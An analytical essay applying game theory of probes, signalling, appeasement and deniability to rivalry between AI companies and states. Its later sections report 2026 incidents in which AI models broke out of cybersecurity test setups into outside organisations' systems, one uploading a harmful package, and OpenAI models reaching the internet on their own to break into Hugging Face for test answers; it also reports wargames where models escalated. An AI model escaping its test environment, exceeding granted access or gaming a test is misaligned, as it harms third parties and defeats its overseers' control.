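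The cost of matching A's probe may vary with B's cash and its other plans, so neither type responds in the same way every time. Say that a tough B matches the cut on the minor model with probability 0.8 and a soft B with probability 0.2. If B matches it, the chance that B is tough rises to 0.8, and A leaves its other prices alone. If B does nothing, Bayes' rule gives:

chance that B is tough = (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

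If B does nothing, A can expect to gain 4.4 by cutting all its prices (0.8 × 8, less 0.2 × 10). B does nothing half the time, so the probe raises A's expected payoff from 0 to 2.2. A should therefore be willing to make the probe if it loses no more than 2.2 in total by doing so. Knowing B's type for certain would be worth 4, because A would then gain 8 half the time and never lose 10.

Now suppose that a tough B matches the cut with a probability of only 0.3, perhaps because the minor model isn't worth fighting over. If B does nothing, the chance that it is tough is 0.35 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.47. That is slightly lower than before but still above 44%, so A should leave its prices alone whatever B does. A has learned something, since a tough B is still one and a half times as likely to match as a soft one, but the result can't change A's decision, so A has wasted whatever it spent on the probe.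 If a soft B matches 20% of the time, the probe has value only when a tough B matches more than 36% of the time.

A probe can also be useless because A is already too confident that B isn't tough. If A initially put the chance that B was tough at only 10%, a matching cut would raise it to about 31%, and A would still go ahead.

A has to estimate the response rates, and a wrong estimate can leave it worse off than if it had not probed. If A believed that a tough B would match 80% of the time when the true figure was 30%, it would take B's failure to match as a good sign, cut all its prices and lose 0.4 on average. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments or from companies in other countries. An American developer that assumed a Chinese rival minded losses as much as it did could easily get both response rates wrong.

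Games offer some evidence of how much probing helps. *RevengeBench* (2026) compared how well four AI models could reconstruct an opponent's strategy with and without probes in five games, including poker. Probing helped in 16 of the 20 model-game combinations. The average improvement was small, though, and weaker models sometimes did worse with probes because they used up their budget on ones that produced nothing they could act on. The opponents were also computer programs, whereas a rival company has a stake in what A concludes.

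### What the prober gives away

A visible probe also works as a signal. A price cut that looks like a probe suggests to B that A is unsure and considering something larger. B might use the warning to sign its customers to longer contracts. If that reduced A's gain against a soft B from 8 to 6, the probe would be worth 1.4 instead of 2.2.

B may draw a conclusion that A did not intend. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic judged the model's cybersecurity abilities too advanced for broad release and gave access to selected partners instead. A rival could have taken this as evidence of caution, a strong lead, or both.

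Spence's condition also applies to A when B tries to judge A's plans. A company could afford a month's discount on a minor model whether or not it planned to cut all its prices, so B learns little from the discount about whether a larger cut is coming. This matters to A because, in the example, B matches the discount only to prevent a larger cut. If B sees no sign of one, it has no reason to spend 2 on matching the discount, even if it is tough.

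A probe can therefore be too cheap to be useful. Suppose a one-day discount would cost A 0.1 and a month-long discount would cost it 1. Suppose also that a tough B would match the one-day discount 30% of the time and the month-long discount 80% of the time, while a soft B would match either one 20% of the time. A would then lose 0.1 by offering the one-day discount and gain 1.2 by offering the month-long one.

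A feeble probe may also make A look weak. Fearon conjectured that a small, half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender isn't resolved enough to send a larger one. Quek's results for sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs are consistent with this, since signals with low costs were no more convincing than signals with none. A soft B might then do nothing because it thinks A would never cut all its prices, a reason that A hadn't considered.

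Finally, B's response to a small step may be a poor guide to how it would respond to a large one. A soft B might match one price for a month because it can bear a small loss, and a tough B might ignore the discount to save money for a bigger fight or to mislead A. The problem can be worse between states because, as *Demonstrating Restraint* points out, a government's conduct today may reveal little about what it would do with much more power or under different leaders. A can reduce the problem by choosing a probe that would involve the same money and decision-makers at B as the larger step. If a junior manager at B can match the discount without asking anyone, A will not learn what B's chief executive would do in a price war.

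## What happens when the rival knows it is being tested

In the price example, a tough B matched A's discount only because it expected a larger cut to follow. A rival that recognises a probe will think about what the prober will conclude from its response. It may resist to look strong, or let the small step pass and save its strength for the larger one. The second choice is a form of appeasement. Game theorists have found that whether appeasement invites further attacks depends on the circumstances, although most observers since the 1930s have assumed that it does.

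### A small attack followed by a larger one

In *When to Appease and When to Punish*, Levine and Ohanian (2024) modelled a challenger that can make a small attack and then a larger one. They call the small attack "probative" because it can reveal how strong the defender is. Each player has a hidden type. A strong defender loses less by punishing the challenger than a weak one does. A normal challenger attacks only if it expects to gain. A committed challenger always makes the small attack and then tries to stop, but sometimes it can't, and the attack grows into the larger one.

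Events happen in this order:

1. The defender announces how severely it will punish each attack.
2. Both players learn their own types.
3. The defender can secretly abandon its announced policy by paying a cost. Otherwise the policy binds it.
4. The challenger makes the small attack or stays out, and the defender responds.
5. A challenger that attacked goes on to the larger attack or tries to stop, and the defender responds again.

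The defender announces its policy before it knows its type, so the announcement can't reveal whether it is strong. Levine and Ohanian let the defender back out later because political preferences change, and a government that promised to resist may no longer want to. The announcement is more than cheap talk because backing out carries a penalty.

In the model, the small attack could be A's discount on a minor AI model and the larger attack could be cuts to all of A's prices, with B as the defender. The table gives values for a worked example.

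| Symbol | Meaning in the model | Equivalent in the price contest | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | A normal challenger's gain from the small attack, when the larger one is worth 1 to it | A's profit from the discount | 0.5 |
| c | The defender's loss from the larger attack, when the small one costs it 1 | B's loss if A cuts all its prices | 4 |
| π | The chance that the challenger is committed | The chance that A would offer the discount whatever B did | 0.2 |
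| λ | The chance that a challenger that tries to stop can't | The chance that customers force A to extend the cuts | 0.5 |
| P | The harm the defender inflicts as punishment | The profit A loses when B retaliates | B's choice |
| ψ | The defender's cost for each unit of harm | What B gives up to take one unit of profit from A | 1 |
| R | The cost of abandoning the announced policy | Refunds B would owe for breaking a promise to match prices | 0.3 |

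For a government that had warned a rival not to cross some line, R would be the political cost of letting it cross.

Suppose at first that all defenders are alike. A normal A would gain 0.5 from the discount and 1 from the larger cuts, or 1.5 in total. If B threatens to inflict 1.5 at the second stage, a normal A has nothing to gain and stays out. Only a committed A still offers the discount, which happens with probability 0.2 and costs B 1. Half the time A then can't stop, so B loses another 4 and spends 1.5 on retaliation. B's expected payoff is:

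−0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × (4 + 1.5) = −0.75

Without the threat, every type of A would offer the discount, and B would avoid the larger cuts only if A was committed and managed to stop. B would lose 1 for certain and another 4 with probability 0.9, for an expected payoff of −4.6. The threat is credible because B expects to lose only 0.15 from retaliation (0.1 × 1.5), compared with 0.3 from abandoning the policy.

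B could instead threaten to inflict the same 1.5 in response to the discount itself. That would deter a normal A just as well, but B would then have to punish every committed A, including those about to stop, and B's payoff would fall to −0.90. By waiting, B finds out whether A meant to go further. Levine and Ohanian prove that when all defenders are alike, the best policy never punishes the small attack.

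### When both types let it pass

If defenders differ, a strong B might lose 1 for each unit of punishment it carries out, and a weak B 4. A weak B would then expect to lose 0.6 by carrying out the threat, so it would rather lose 0.3 by abandoning it. A can't see whether B has done so.

If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is strong, a strong B can offset A's doubt by threatening a punishment of 2.5, which keeps A's expected punishment at 1.5 (0.6 × 2.5). A strong B would expect to spend 0.25 on retaliation, less than 0.3, so it keeps to its policy and a normal A stays out. If a committed A offers the discount, neither type of B responds. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which silence has a likelihood ratio of 1. A normal A that tried the discount anyway and took the silence for weakness would still have a 60% chance of losing 2.5 at the next step.

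In this equilibrium, weak defenders appease just as reliably as strong ones, so appeasement isn't strictly a signal of anything, though Levine and Ohanian describe it as a signal of strength. A normal A stays out because it already believes that B is probably strong and would keep its word.

### When only the weak let it pass

This kind of deterrence fails if A thinks the chance that B is strong is 40% instead of 60%. A strong B would have to threaten to inflict 3.75 and would expect to lose 0.375 by carrying out the threat, so it too would rather abandon the policy. B's best remaining equilibrium is a separating one, in which every A offers the discount. A strong B retaliates at once, inflicting 0.8, and threatens to inflict 2 if A goes further. A weak B does nothing at either stage.

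Inflicting a loss of 0.8 on A is just enough retaliation to discourage a weak B from imitating a strong one. If a weak B retaliated this much, a normal A would take it for strong and stop. The weak B would then avoid a loss of 4 with probability 0.8, an expected saving of 3.2. But it would also lose 3.2 by retaliating, so it would gain nothing overall, whereas a strong B loses only 0.8. Retaliation here also meets the condition that education meets in Spence's model.

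A normal A gains 1.5 if B is weak. If B is strong, A gains 0.5 from the discount, loses 0.8 to the first punishment and then tries to stop. Half the time it fails to stop and loses another 2, so on average it ends up with −1.3. Since A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is weak, it expects to gain 0.38 by probing.

B's costs are the same in both equilibria, and only A's initial belief has changed. In this example, the equilibrium switches when that belief is at 50%. An outsider who saw B ignore the discount could not tell what that meant without knowing how strong A had initially thought B was.

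Levine and Ohanian apply both equilibria to history. They put Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, in the pooling equilibrium because Britain let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938 but declared war when Germany invaded Poland a year later. Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974 also met little response, and Turkey made no larger attack in the next 49 years. Kosovo is one of their separating cases, since NATO answered Serbian attacks there with a bombing campaign in 1999 and no larger attack followed. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because Levine and Ohanian infer each side's type from how the case ended. Hitler may equally have invaded Poland because the 1938 concession convinced him that Britain would not fight, which is the usual objection to appeasement.

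### The case for answering every challenge

The mathematical study of the usual objection began with a puzzle from the economist Reinhard Selten. He imagined a chain store that faces one possible competitor after another, each in a different town. In theory every competitor enters and the store never fights, even though fighting the first few seems an obvious way to frighten off the rest. Fighting the last competitor would be pointless, because there would be nobody left to frighten. The second-last competitor can work this out, so it has nothing to fear either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier competitor, back to the first.

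Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that slight doubt about whether the store prefers to fight reverses this result. In their main example, a competitor gains 0.5 if the store gives way and loses 0.5 if it fights. Competitors think there is a 10% chance that the store is strong, meaning it prefers to fight. A weak store loses 1 in each fight. With 20 competitors, the first 17 would stay out, because even a weak store would probably fight them to protect its reputation.

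If one of the first 16 competitors entered by mistake, a weak store would certainly fight, so later competitors would learn nothing from the fight. If the store gave way, they would all conclude that it was weak. Kreps and Wilson have to assume this last step because Bayes' rule doesn't cover it. With only three competitors left, a weak store has less to protect and fights a third of the time. A strong store is then three times as likely to fight as a weak one, so a fight raises the chance that the store is strong from 10% to 25%.

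Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result for a store that would always rather share a single market than fight over it, provided competitors suspect that it follows a fixed rule of fighting everyone. A reputation is worth more when it can deter more future challenges, so an AI company that expects a dozen rivals to test its prices has more reason to match the first discount than one that expects a single decisive contest. Their example is Procter & Gamble, which met fierce price wars when it took its Folger's coffee into eastern American markets against Maxwell House. The price wars may have helped persuade Procter & Gamble to stay out of New York City.

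Kreps and Wilson note that their analysis also holds for one rival with repeated chances to enter, so the number of challengers does not explain the disagreement with Levine and Ohanian. The more important difference is that Levine and Ohanian's defender can make a promise that it would be worse off breaking. If B has promised to punish the larger step and A believes it, B can safely ignore the small one. Selten's store has no such promise and can rely only on its past conduct.

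A tough reputation can also be expensive to maintain. When Kreps and Wilson made the store unsure about its challenger as well, each side had a reputation to protect and might keep fighting, hoping the other would give up first, as in a price war. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) added a stream of public news about the store's type. The news tends to expose a weak store, so it gains less by pretending to be tough. If fighting costs more than a certain amount, even a very patient store with a long future cannot count on deterring everyone. A listed company has to publish accounts, which would make it harder to bluff about how long it could afford a price war.

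### Why a strong rival may hold back

Fighting one challenger can use up what a defender needs to deter the next. Treisman's *Rational Appeasement* added this constraint to a version of the chain-store game with two challengers. Suppose B can afford only one price war, and a third company is watching how it treats A. If B matches A's cuts, the third company knows that B can't match its own, so B may let A's discount pass to keep a threat against the third company. When even highly resolved defenders would do this, giving way to A doesn't show that B lacks resolve. In one version of the model, once fighting costs enough, the only equilibria are ones in which even highly resolved defenders give way to the first challenger.

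Treisman contrasts imperial Britain, which made selective concessions and apparently slowed its decline, with Spain under Philip IV, which fought to defend its reputation and declined faster. Treisman also notes that scholars have found only sketchy evidence that backing down makes a state look irresolute. A prober should therefore consider what else its rival is dealing with before drawing conclusions from the rival's silence.

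B may also hide its strength. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) begins with an example from the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, American leaders deciding whether to advance into North Korea looked for signs that China would intervene. China issued warnings, but its visible preparations were so slight that the Americans discounted the warnings. Even in late November, American commanders estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in Korea. China had moved in over 300,000 troops, who hid by day, and they defeated the next American-led offensive.

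Slantchev explains this with a model in which one player demands a share of a prize and the other either accepts or goes to war. The second player can arm before the war, but this is worthwhile only against a strong demander. Say that a strong demander would win 80% of the time if the second player is unarmed and 50% if it is armed, while a weak demander would win 40% and 30% of the time. Arming costs 0.2 of the prize, and war costs each side 0.1. The second player should then arm only if it thinks the demander is more than 50% likely to be strong.

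If the chance that the demander is strong starts at 60%, there is an equilibrium in which a strong demander asks for 80% of the prize only a third of the time. The second player refuses that demand a quarter of the time and goes to war armed. The other two-thirds of the time, a strong demander pretends to be weak by asking for 70%, as a weak one always does, and the second player accepts. After seeing a demand for 70%, the second player puts the chance that the demander is strong at 50%, just low enough that it would not arm. Strong demanders pretend less often when surprise is more valuable. If arming would cut a strong demander's chance of winning to 40% instead of 50%, the second player would arm on weaker evidence, and a strong demander would pretend only a third of the time.

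In Slantchev's model, the player with the secret makes a demand, whereas a rival facing a probe responds to someone else's move. But the rival has a similar temptation to hide its strength. B might not respond to A's discount because it has a better model nearly ready and wants A to commit to a price war first.

### A small step as a test of the prober

A probe also gives the rival evidence about the prober. Gurantz and Hirsch (2017), in *Fear, Appeasement, and the Effectiveness of Deterrence*, studied a defender that fears what the challenger will do later. They found that even a very minor transgression can test the challenger's future aims, which can make the defender's threat to go to war over it credible.

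Suppose B has warned that it will treat any discount as the start of a price war. If A had modest aims, it would rarely risk that for a small profit, but it might if it planned to cut all its prices. If A would offer the discount 5% of the time in the first case and 90% of the time in the second, the likelihood ratio is 18. If B initially saw a 10% chance that A planned the larger cuts, the discount would raise its estimate to two thirds. It could then make sense for B to respond out of all proportion to the discount. B's fear of larger cuts can therefore benefit B, because it gives A reason to take the warning seriously.

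In Levine and Ohanian's model, the defender does better by waiting, partly because the small attack does not help the larger one. In Gurantz and Hirsch's model, the transgression has military value, so letting it pass can leave the defender in a weaker position if war comes later. Whether B should wait therefore depends on whether A's small step makes the next one easier. A month's discount on a minor model probably would not make it easier, but hiring away the team that builds B's best models would.

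### Where the assumptions fail

In Levine and Ohanian's model, both players know that the small attack can lead to exactly one larger one, so they understand what the second-stage threat covers. AI rivals may lack this understanding. A might extend its discount for a month, then add a second model, then a third. B would have to decide which of these was the larger attack, and A could exploit the doubt, as in salami tactics. B could remove the doubt by saying in advance which step it would treat as the larger attack, but this would also tell A how far it could safely go. Levine and Ohanian also assume that a is less than λ/(1 − λ), which is 1 in the worked example. This excludes a challenger that plans from the start to take the small gain and leave.

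The defender may also be a coalition. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, modelled one whose members vote on whether to retaliate. Suppose four resolute members each vote to retaliate with probability 0.8 after a real attack and 0.1 after a false alarm. If three votes are enough, the coalition retaliates after 82% of real attacks and fewer than 1% of false alarms. If all four must agree, it almost never retaliates after a false alarm, but it retaliates after only 41% of real attacks.

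The voting rule also affects what a prober can learn from silence. In a half-hearted coalition, each member votes to retaliate against a real attack with probability 0.3. When three of the four votes are enough, this coalition is about five times as likely as the resolute one to stay silent. When all four members must agree, it is only 1.7 times as likely. Companies that had promised to slow down together might have to agree on a response to a member that broke the promise, and their silence could reflect the voting rule more than a lack of resolve. Aambø assumes that members vote independently, which is unlikely among allies that share intelligence.

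Finally, the models treat types as fixed. Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, defends a version of this assumption by arguing that an actor who changes course after learning something may have changed only its estimate of the consequences, not its preferences. However, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, found evidence that an attack can increase resolve itself. They had Americans read about a confrontation between American and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea. When the story included an attack on the American military, 64% of readers were willing to use force, compared with 40% when it did not.

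To test whether the attack had simply taught readers that China was hostile, Dafoe and colleagues compared a near miss with an accidental collision that killed an American pilot. The collision made readers more willing to escalate without changing their beliefs about China's intentions or military strength. Reading that a pilot had died in a storm on a routine patrol did not make them more willing to escalate.

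A hostile probe may therefore create some of the resistance that A observes. In Levine and Ohanian's terms, anger would lower B's cost of punishing A and could turn a weak B into a strong one. However, the evidence comes from members of the public reading about a death, and B's managers might not feel much anger about a discount. They might react more strongly if A stole from them or accused them in public.

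### Reading silence, a weak answer and an excessive answer

Silence is good evidence of weakness if a strong rival would have had to respond at once. A strong B is most likely to have to do so when it has made no believable promise about the larger step, other challengers are watching, and A's small step makes its next one easier. A strong B might also stay silent if abandoning a standing policy would hurt it or if it would gain from surprise. A can check some of this by looking at how B treated other rivals. If B has ignored every small discount for years but has always fought large ones, its silence about another small one should hardly change A's estimate of its strength. A also needs to know that B noticed the probe and was able to respond.

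A learns little from a weak answer if a weak rival would be willing to give the same one. In the separating example, B had to inflict 0.8 to show that it was strong. A weak B would lose only 1.2 by inflicting 0.3, and it would accept that loss if doing so could save it an expected 3.2. A weak answer also doesn't prove that B is weak. In Slantchev's example, the modest demand lowered the chance that the player was strong only from 60% to 50%. A weak answer is more informative when B has nothing to gain from surprise and has a reputation to protect, because a strong B would then have wanted to do more.

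An excessive response may show that B is strong, but beyond a certain point the excess adds no evidence of strength. Once B has inflicted 0.8, A knows B is strong, and inflicting 2 would only leave B worse off. The excess is better evidence of B's other motives. B may want to impress other rivals, but if it responds harshly where only A can see, it is more likely to be angry or to believe that A is planning something worse. Early in a long series of challenges, a harsh response may not even show strength, since Kreps and Wilson's weak store would fight too.

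An excessive response may also be deliberate. Slantchev argues in *Military Threats* that powerful states may have to mobilise far more force than the stakes seem to justify before others take their threats seriously. But that could be dangerous for a state with a large lead in AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, the leading state tries to convince its rival that it would not abuse its lead, because a rival that expects the worst may attack first. A crushing response to a small probe would show resolve, but it could also confirm the rival's fear of abuse.

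## Small, reversible and deniable actions

A prober that fears an excessive response has reason to make its action small, reversible and deniable. An action can have any of these properties without the others. A company that publishes the weights of a minor AI model, meaning the numbers that make up the trained model, takes a small but irreversible step. A company that cuts off all its foreign customers takes a large step, but it can readmit them the next day. President Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia was deniable, but it was neither small nor reversible. Each property gives the prober some protection but makes the rival's response harder to interpret.

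### When nobody notices

A small step limits what the prober can lose and gives the rival less reason to hit back hard. But the rival is also less likely to notice it. In the earlier price example, A expected a tough B to match its discount 80% of the time and a soft B 20% of the time. If B has only an even chance of noticing the discount, those rates fall to 40% and 10%.

A match is still four times as likely from a tough B as from a soft one, but silence is now much weaker evidence. It used to be four times as likely from a soft B as from a tough one, and is now only one and a half times as likely (90% against 60%). If B does nothing, A should put the chance that B is tough at 40%, up from 20%. That is still just low enough for A to cut all its prices, but the probe is now worth only 0.6 to A, down from 2.2.

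This assumes that both types of company are equally likely to notice. If tough companies also watch their rivals more closely, A learns a little more from silence, though it may learn only that B has poor monitoring.

Even a serious intrusion can go unnoticed. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had accidentally broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two organisations the company managed to reach had not detected anything, so their silence did not mean they had decided to let the matter pass.

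### When the rival has a different rule for small acts

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia ignored the incident in public and did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. If Turkey had shot down the drone to test how Russia would react to losing the jet, the result would have badly misled it.

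In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the presence of a crew could explain such a difference. The study used seven wargames with 28 players, all with military experience, in teams of three to five. Each team played American military planners and had 30 minutes to respond after Katunia, an invented country, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. The teams read otherwise identical scenarios, but four were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone and three that it was an MC-12, a small plane, whose crew of four had died.

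None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. One army officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Lin-Greenberg gave a similar story to 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

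Price doesn't explain the difference. A crewed MC-12 costs $17 million, while the American navy drone that Iran shot down in 2019 cost $130 million. President Trump remarked that nobody had been in the drone, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of airstrikes. For a prober, an act is small only if the target treats it as small, and the target may not judge it by the money lost.

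The teams that lost a drone responded in other ways. One moved its flights further from the border, and another planned a new reconnaissance mission to show resolve. A third planned to send fighter escorts with future drones and threatened force if Katunia attacked again, a threat Katunia would have missed if it had been watching only for missiles. This threat resembles the best policy in Levine and Ohanian's model when all defenders are alike, which is to let the small attack pass while promising to punish a larger one.

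Seven games are too few for statistical tests, and the players were American planners, not elected leaders who answer to voters. Lin-Greenberg also notes that wargames can show that a response is plausible but can't predict one. The restraint may not last, since repeated losses could provoke a harsher response, especially from a country with few drones.

Restraint may also invite more probes. In a later talk, reported in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg argued that drones make leaders more willing to start confrontations, so conflicts become more frequent but generally milder. A country that loses a drone every week may decide that its rule for responding to drone losses was too lenient. A rival that relied on the old rule would find out only when the response changed.

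### Taking back an act but not its effects

A prober that can withdraw a step can limit its losses if the response is worse than it expected. Soviet leaders apparently reasoned this way over Berlin in 1958. But withdrawing a step does not necessarily undo its effects.

In one of the accidents Anthropic reported, a model uploaded a harmful software package to a public library that programmers use. The library's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, and removing it from the library did not help those systems.

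A developer can switch off a model that it offers only through its own service, but once it publishes the weights, others can keep copies and run them on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, investigated a break-in. It first tried to analyse the intruder's actions with models hosted by other companies, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own computers, so the model's developer could not have stopped the analysis by withdrawing the model that week.

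A company that published its weights to see whether rivals would publish theirs could not take them back if the rivals didn't. Switching off a hosted model doesn't fully undo its release either, because rivals have seen what it can do and know that such a model is possible.

The rival's countermeasures can also outlast the step that prompted them. After the break-in, Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the intruder in, replaced the affected passwords and keys, and changed its alarms so that a serious alert would reach someone within minutes. If the intruder had wanted to measure Hugging Face's defences before a larger attack, these changes would have made the findings out of date. Chip controls can also have effects that continue after they are withdrawn, if the target has begun to make its own chips in the meantime.

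Reversibility also affects how the rival responds at the time. Suppose that A sells computing power to B and suspends sales for a month to find out whether B would build its own data centre. Building one would cost B 12, and each month without A's computers costs it 1. If B expects sales to resume after a month, it will wait rather than spend 12 to save 1. A might conclude that B is unable or unwilling to build, even though B would have built if it had expected the suspension to last more than a year.

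But the suspension might convince B that A will suspend sales twice a year for the next ten years. B would then expect a total of 20 months without A's computers and would build the data centre, so A could lose B as a customer even if it resumed sales the next day.

A would learn more by looking for responses that make sense even if B is unsure how long the suspension will last. For example, asking other suppliers for prices takes little effort and is more useful to a company that is seriously considering a permanent change. A should also expect B to learn from how the suspension ends. If B complains and A resumes sales the next morning, B may conclude that complaining works.

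### Acts that the rival can pretend not to see

Deniability can protect a prober by making it easier for the rival to hold back. A government may feel it has to retaliate if its citizens have just watched a foreign attack on television. It has more freedom to choose whether to retaliate if the public doesn't know about the attack or nobody can prove who was responsible.

*Secret Wars*, by the political scientist Austin Carson, examines secret interventions from the Spanish Civil War to Iran's supply of weapons to militias in Iraq after 2003, including air combat between Soviet and American pilots during the Korean War. As a review in Lawfare explains, rival powers often knew about each other's secret activities but helped to keep them secret so that the war would not grow. Part of the reasoning, according to a review from H-Diplo/ISSF, is that a government that hides its intervention keeps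 it from hawkish members of the public and from domestic politicians who might push for escalation.

This restraint helps keep the peace but weakens the prober's evidence, because a rival's response to a hidden act may be a poor guide to how it would respond to an open one. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be resolute or irresolute. A resolute B would retaliate against an open intrusion 80% of the time, and an irresolute B 20% of the time. Both would usually prefer to keep quiet about a deniable intrusion, so they would retaliate only 10% and 5% of the time, respectively.

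If B says nothing about an open intrusion, the chance that it is resolute falls from 50% to 20%, but if the intrusion is deniable, the chance falls only to about 49%. A may mistakenly treat silence about a deniable intrusion as if the intrusion had been open. It might then take a large open step, believing that B will probably give way, when B is about as likely to be resolute as not.

Leaders who would rather avoid a fight may still retaliate against an open attack because voters demand it. A may also need to know how strong that pressure would be, but it can't find out through a deniable action that B's voters never hear about.

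However, hidden acts can still be informative. In *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo challenge the usual view that secrecy and signalling are incompatible, citing episodes such as the bombing of Cambodia, which suggest that leaders have used covert action to convey their intentions and coerce adversaries. In Fearon's terms, a secret bombing campaign still sinks costs, because the bombs and aircraft cost as much as they would in a public one. It ties the leader's hands less, because the public hasn't heard a promise that the leader could break.

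The same reasoning applies to the rival's answer. In an interview with E-International Relations, Carson said that the work with Yarhi-Milo also explored whether covert retaliation can express resolve. If B answers a hidden intrusion with a costly hidden operation of its own, the public has not pushed its leaders to respond, so the operation is fairly good evidence that they are willing to fight. A prober that looks only at B's public statements would miss this evidence.

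Carson also points out that a country may intervene more often if it is confident its rival won't expose it, because intervening is then less risky. A rival that has ignored several deniable acts might therefore expose or punish the next one, even if it is no worse than the others.

All of this requires B to know that A was responsible. People being bombed usually have a good idea of who is doing it, but the victim of a cyberattack may not. If B has no idea that A was involved, its response can't show how it would treat A.

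A government can solve that problem by admitting what it did, but it then gives up the protection of deniability. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) covers American operations against Iran and Russia that officials had begun to discuss openly. Officials told reporters that they were also developing ways to target senior Russian leaders if Moscow interfered in the 2020 election. The article treats these statements as tying hands, because the government could not easily back away from them without losing credibility. A government that acts anonymously can back down without that loss, however much damage its operation does.

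### Crisis games with machines in them

Autonomous systems add another difficulty, since a rival may have to work out whether a person chose an act at all. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) used a wargame at RAND to study conflict involving such systems. It concluded that deterrence had mostly involved people trying to understand other people, but that with autonomous systems, people might also need to predict what machines will do, for example, and machines might need to interpret people. The report suggests that past cases in which autonomous systems mistakenly attacked friendly forces or civilians could help planners anticipate accidents with more advanced systems. It also recommends that governments evaluate how likely new systems are to cause escalation.

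CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 that randomly varied how much AI a rival great power used. The variation had no observable effect on strategy, and players tended to combine several instruments of power whatever the rival's level of AI. The games did not study crises that the AI itself had started.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models chose their moves at the same time. Each move consisted of a public signal of the model's intended action and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

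No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even when losing badly, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. A prober could not have used a refusal to give way to tell which of the three models it faced, because all three always refused.

Deadlines greatly changed the models' win rates. Against other models, Claude won all its games without a deadline but only 33% of those with one, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning 75%. When these two played each other, Claude won all three games without a deadline and lost all three with one. Win rates don't directly measure resolve, but Payne also describes one model as passive in the open-ended games and hawkish when it faced defeat by a deadline. An opponent that had tested that model in a calm moment would have learned little about how it would act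 in a crisis. Developers have since released stronger models, and 21 games are too few to establish how any model would behave in general.

The games also included accidents. With a small probability, the game replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent a misunderstanding, an unauthorised act or a technical failure. The game told that model about the accident but showed its opponent only the action, leaving the opponent to judge whether it was deliberate.

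### The 2026 test intrusions

AI companies had accidents of this kind in 2026, when models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta entered the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Anthropic and Meta incidents to configuration errors that gave models access to the internet. Google's three intrusions in May had a similar cause, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). OpenAI's models gained internet access on their own and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test.

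None of these intrusions was a probe as defined here. Nobody had ordered them, and there is no sign that any of the companies was considering a larger step against the victims or waiting to see how they would respond. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". But Hugging Face had no way to know this at the time. It could see that a sophisticated intruder had reached some internal data and passwords without tampering with any public models, and a careful rival testing its defences might have done the same.

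IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* dates the attack to 11–13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said the company had suspected a leading AI lab because the attack was so sophisticated, according to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*. OpenAI investigated after a security alert on 19 July and the next day connected its models to the break-in. It informed Hugging Face and announced its role on 21 July.

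In Payne's games, the side that had an accident always knew about it. OpenAI did not realise it was responsible for the attack until a week afterwards. If Hugging Face had called on 14 July to ask whether OpenAI was responsible, OpenAI would probably have said no and believed it. Fearon was concerned with rivals that know the truth and lie about it, but here an honest company could have given the wrong answer.

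Once the owner does know, it still has to convince the victim. Saying "It was an accident" is not enough, because a company that had broken in on purpose would say the same. By Spence's reasoning, the victim should look for an action that would hurt a guilty company more than an innocent one, such as opening its records to outsiders. OpenAI (2026) brought in METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to assess its models' behaviour. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR that covered transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information.

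On the day of OpenAI's announcement, without waiting for those investigations, Delangue expressed a strong belief that there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two companies were already working together on the response, and rivals with less reason to trust each other might have taken longer to reach that view.

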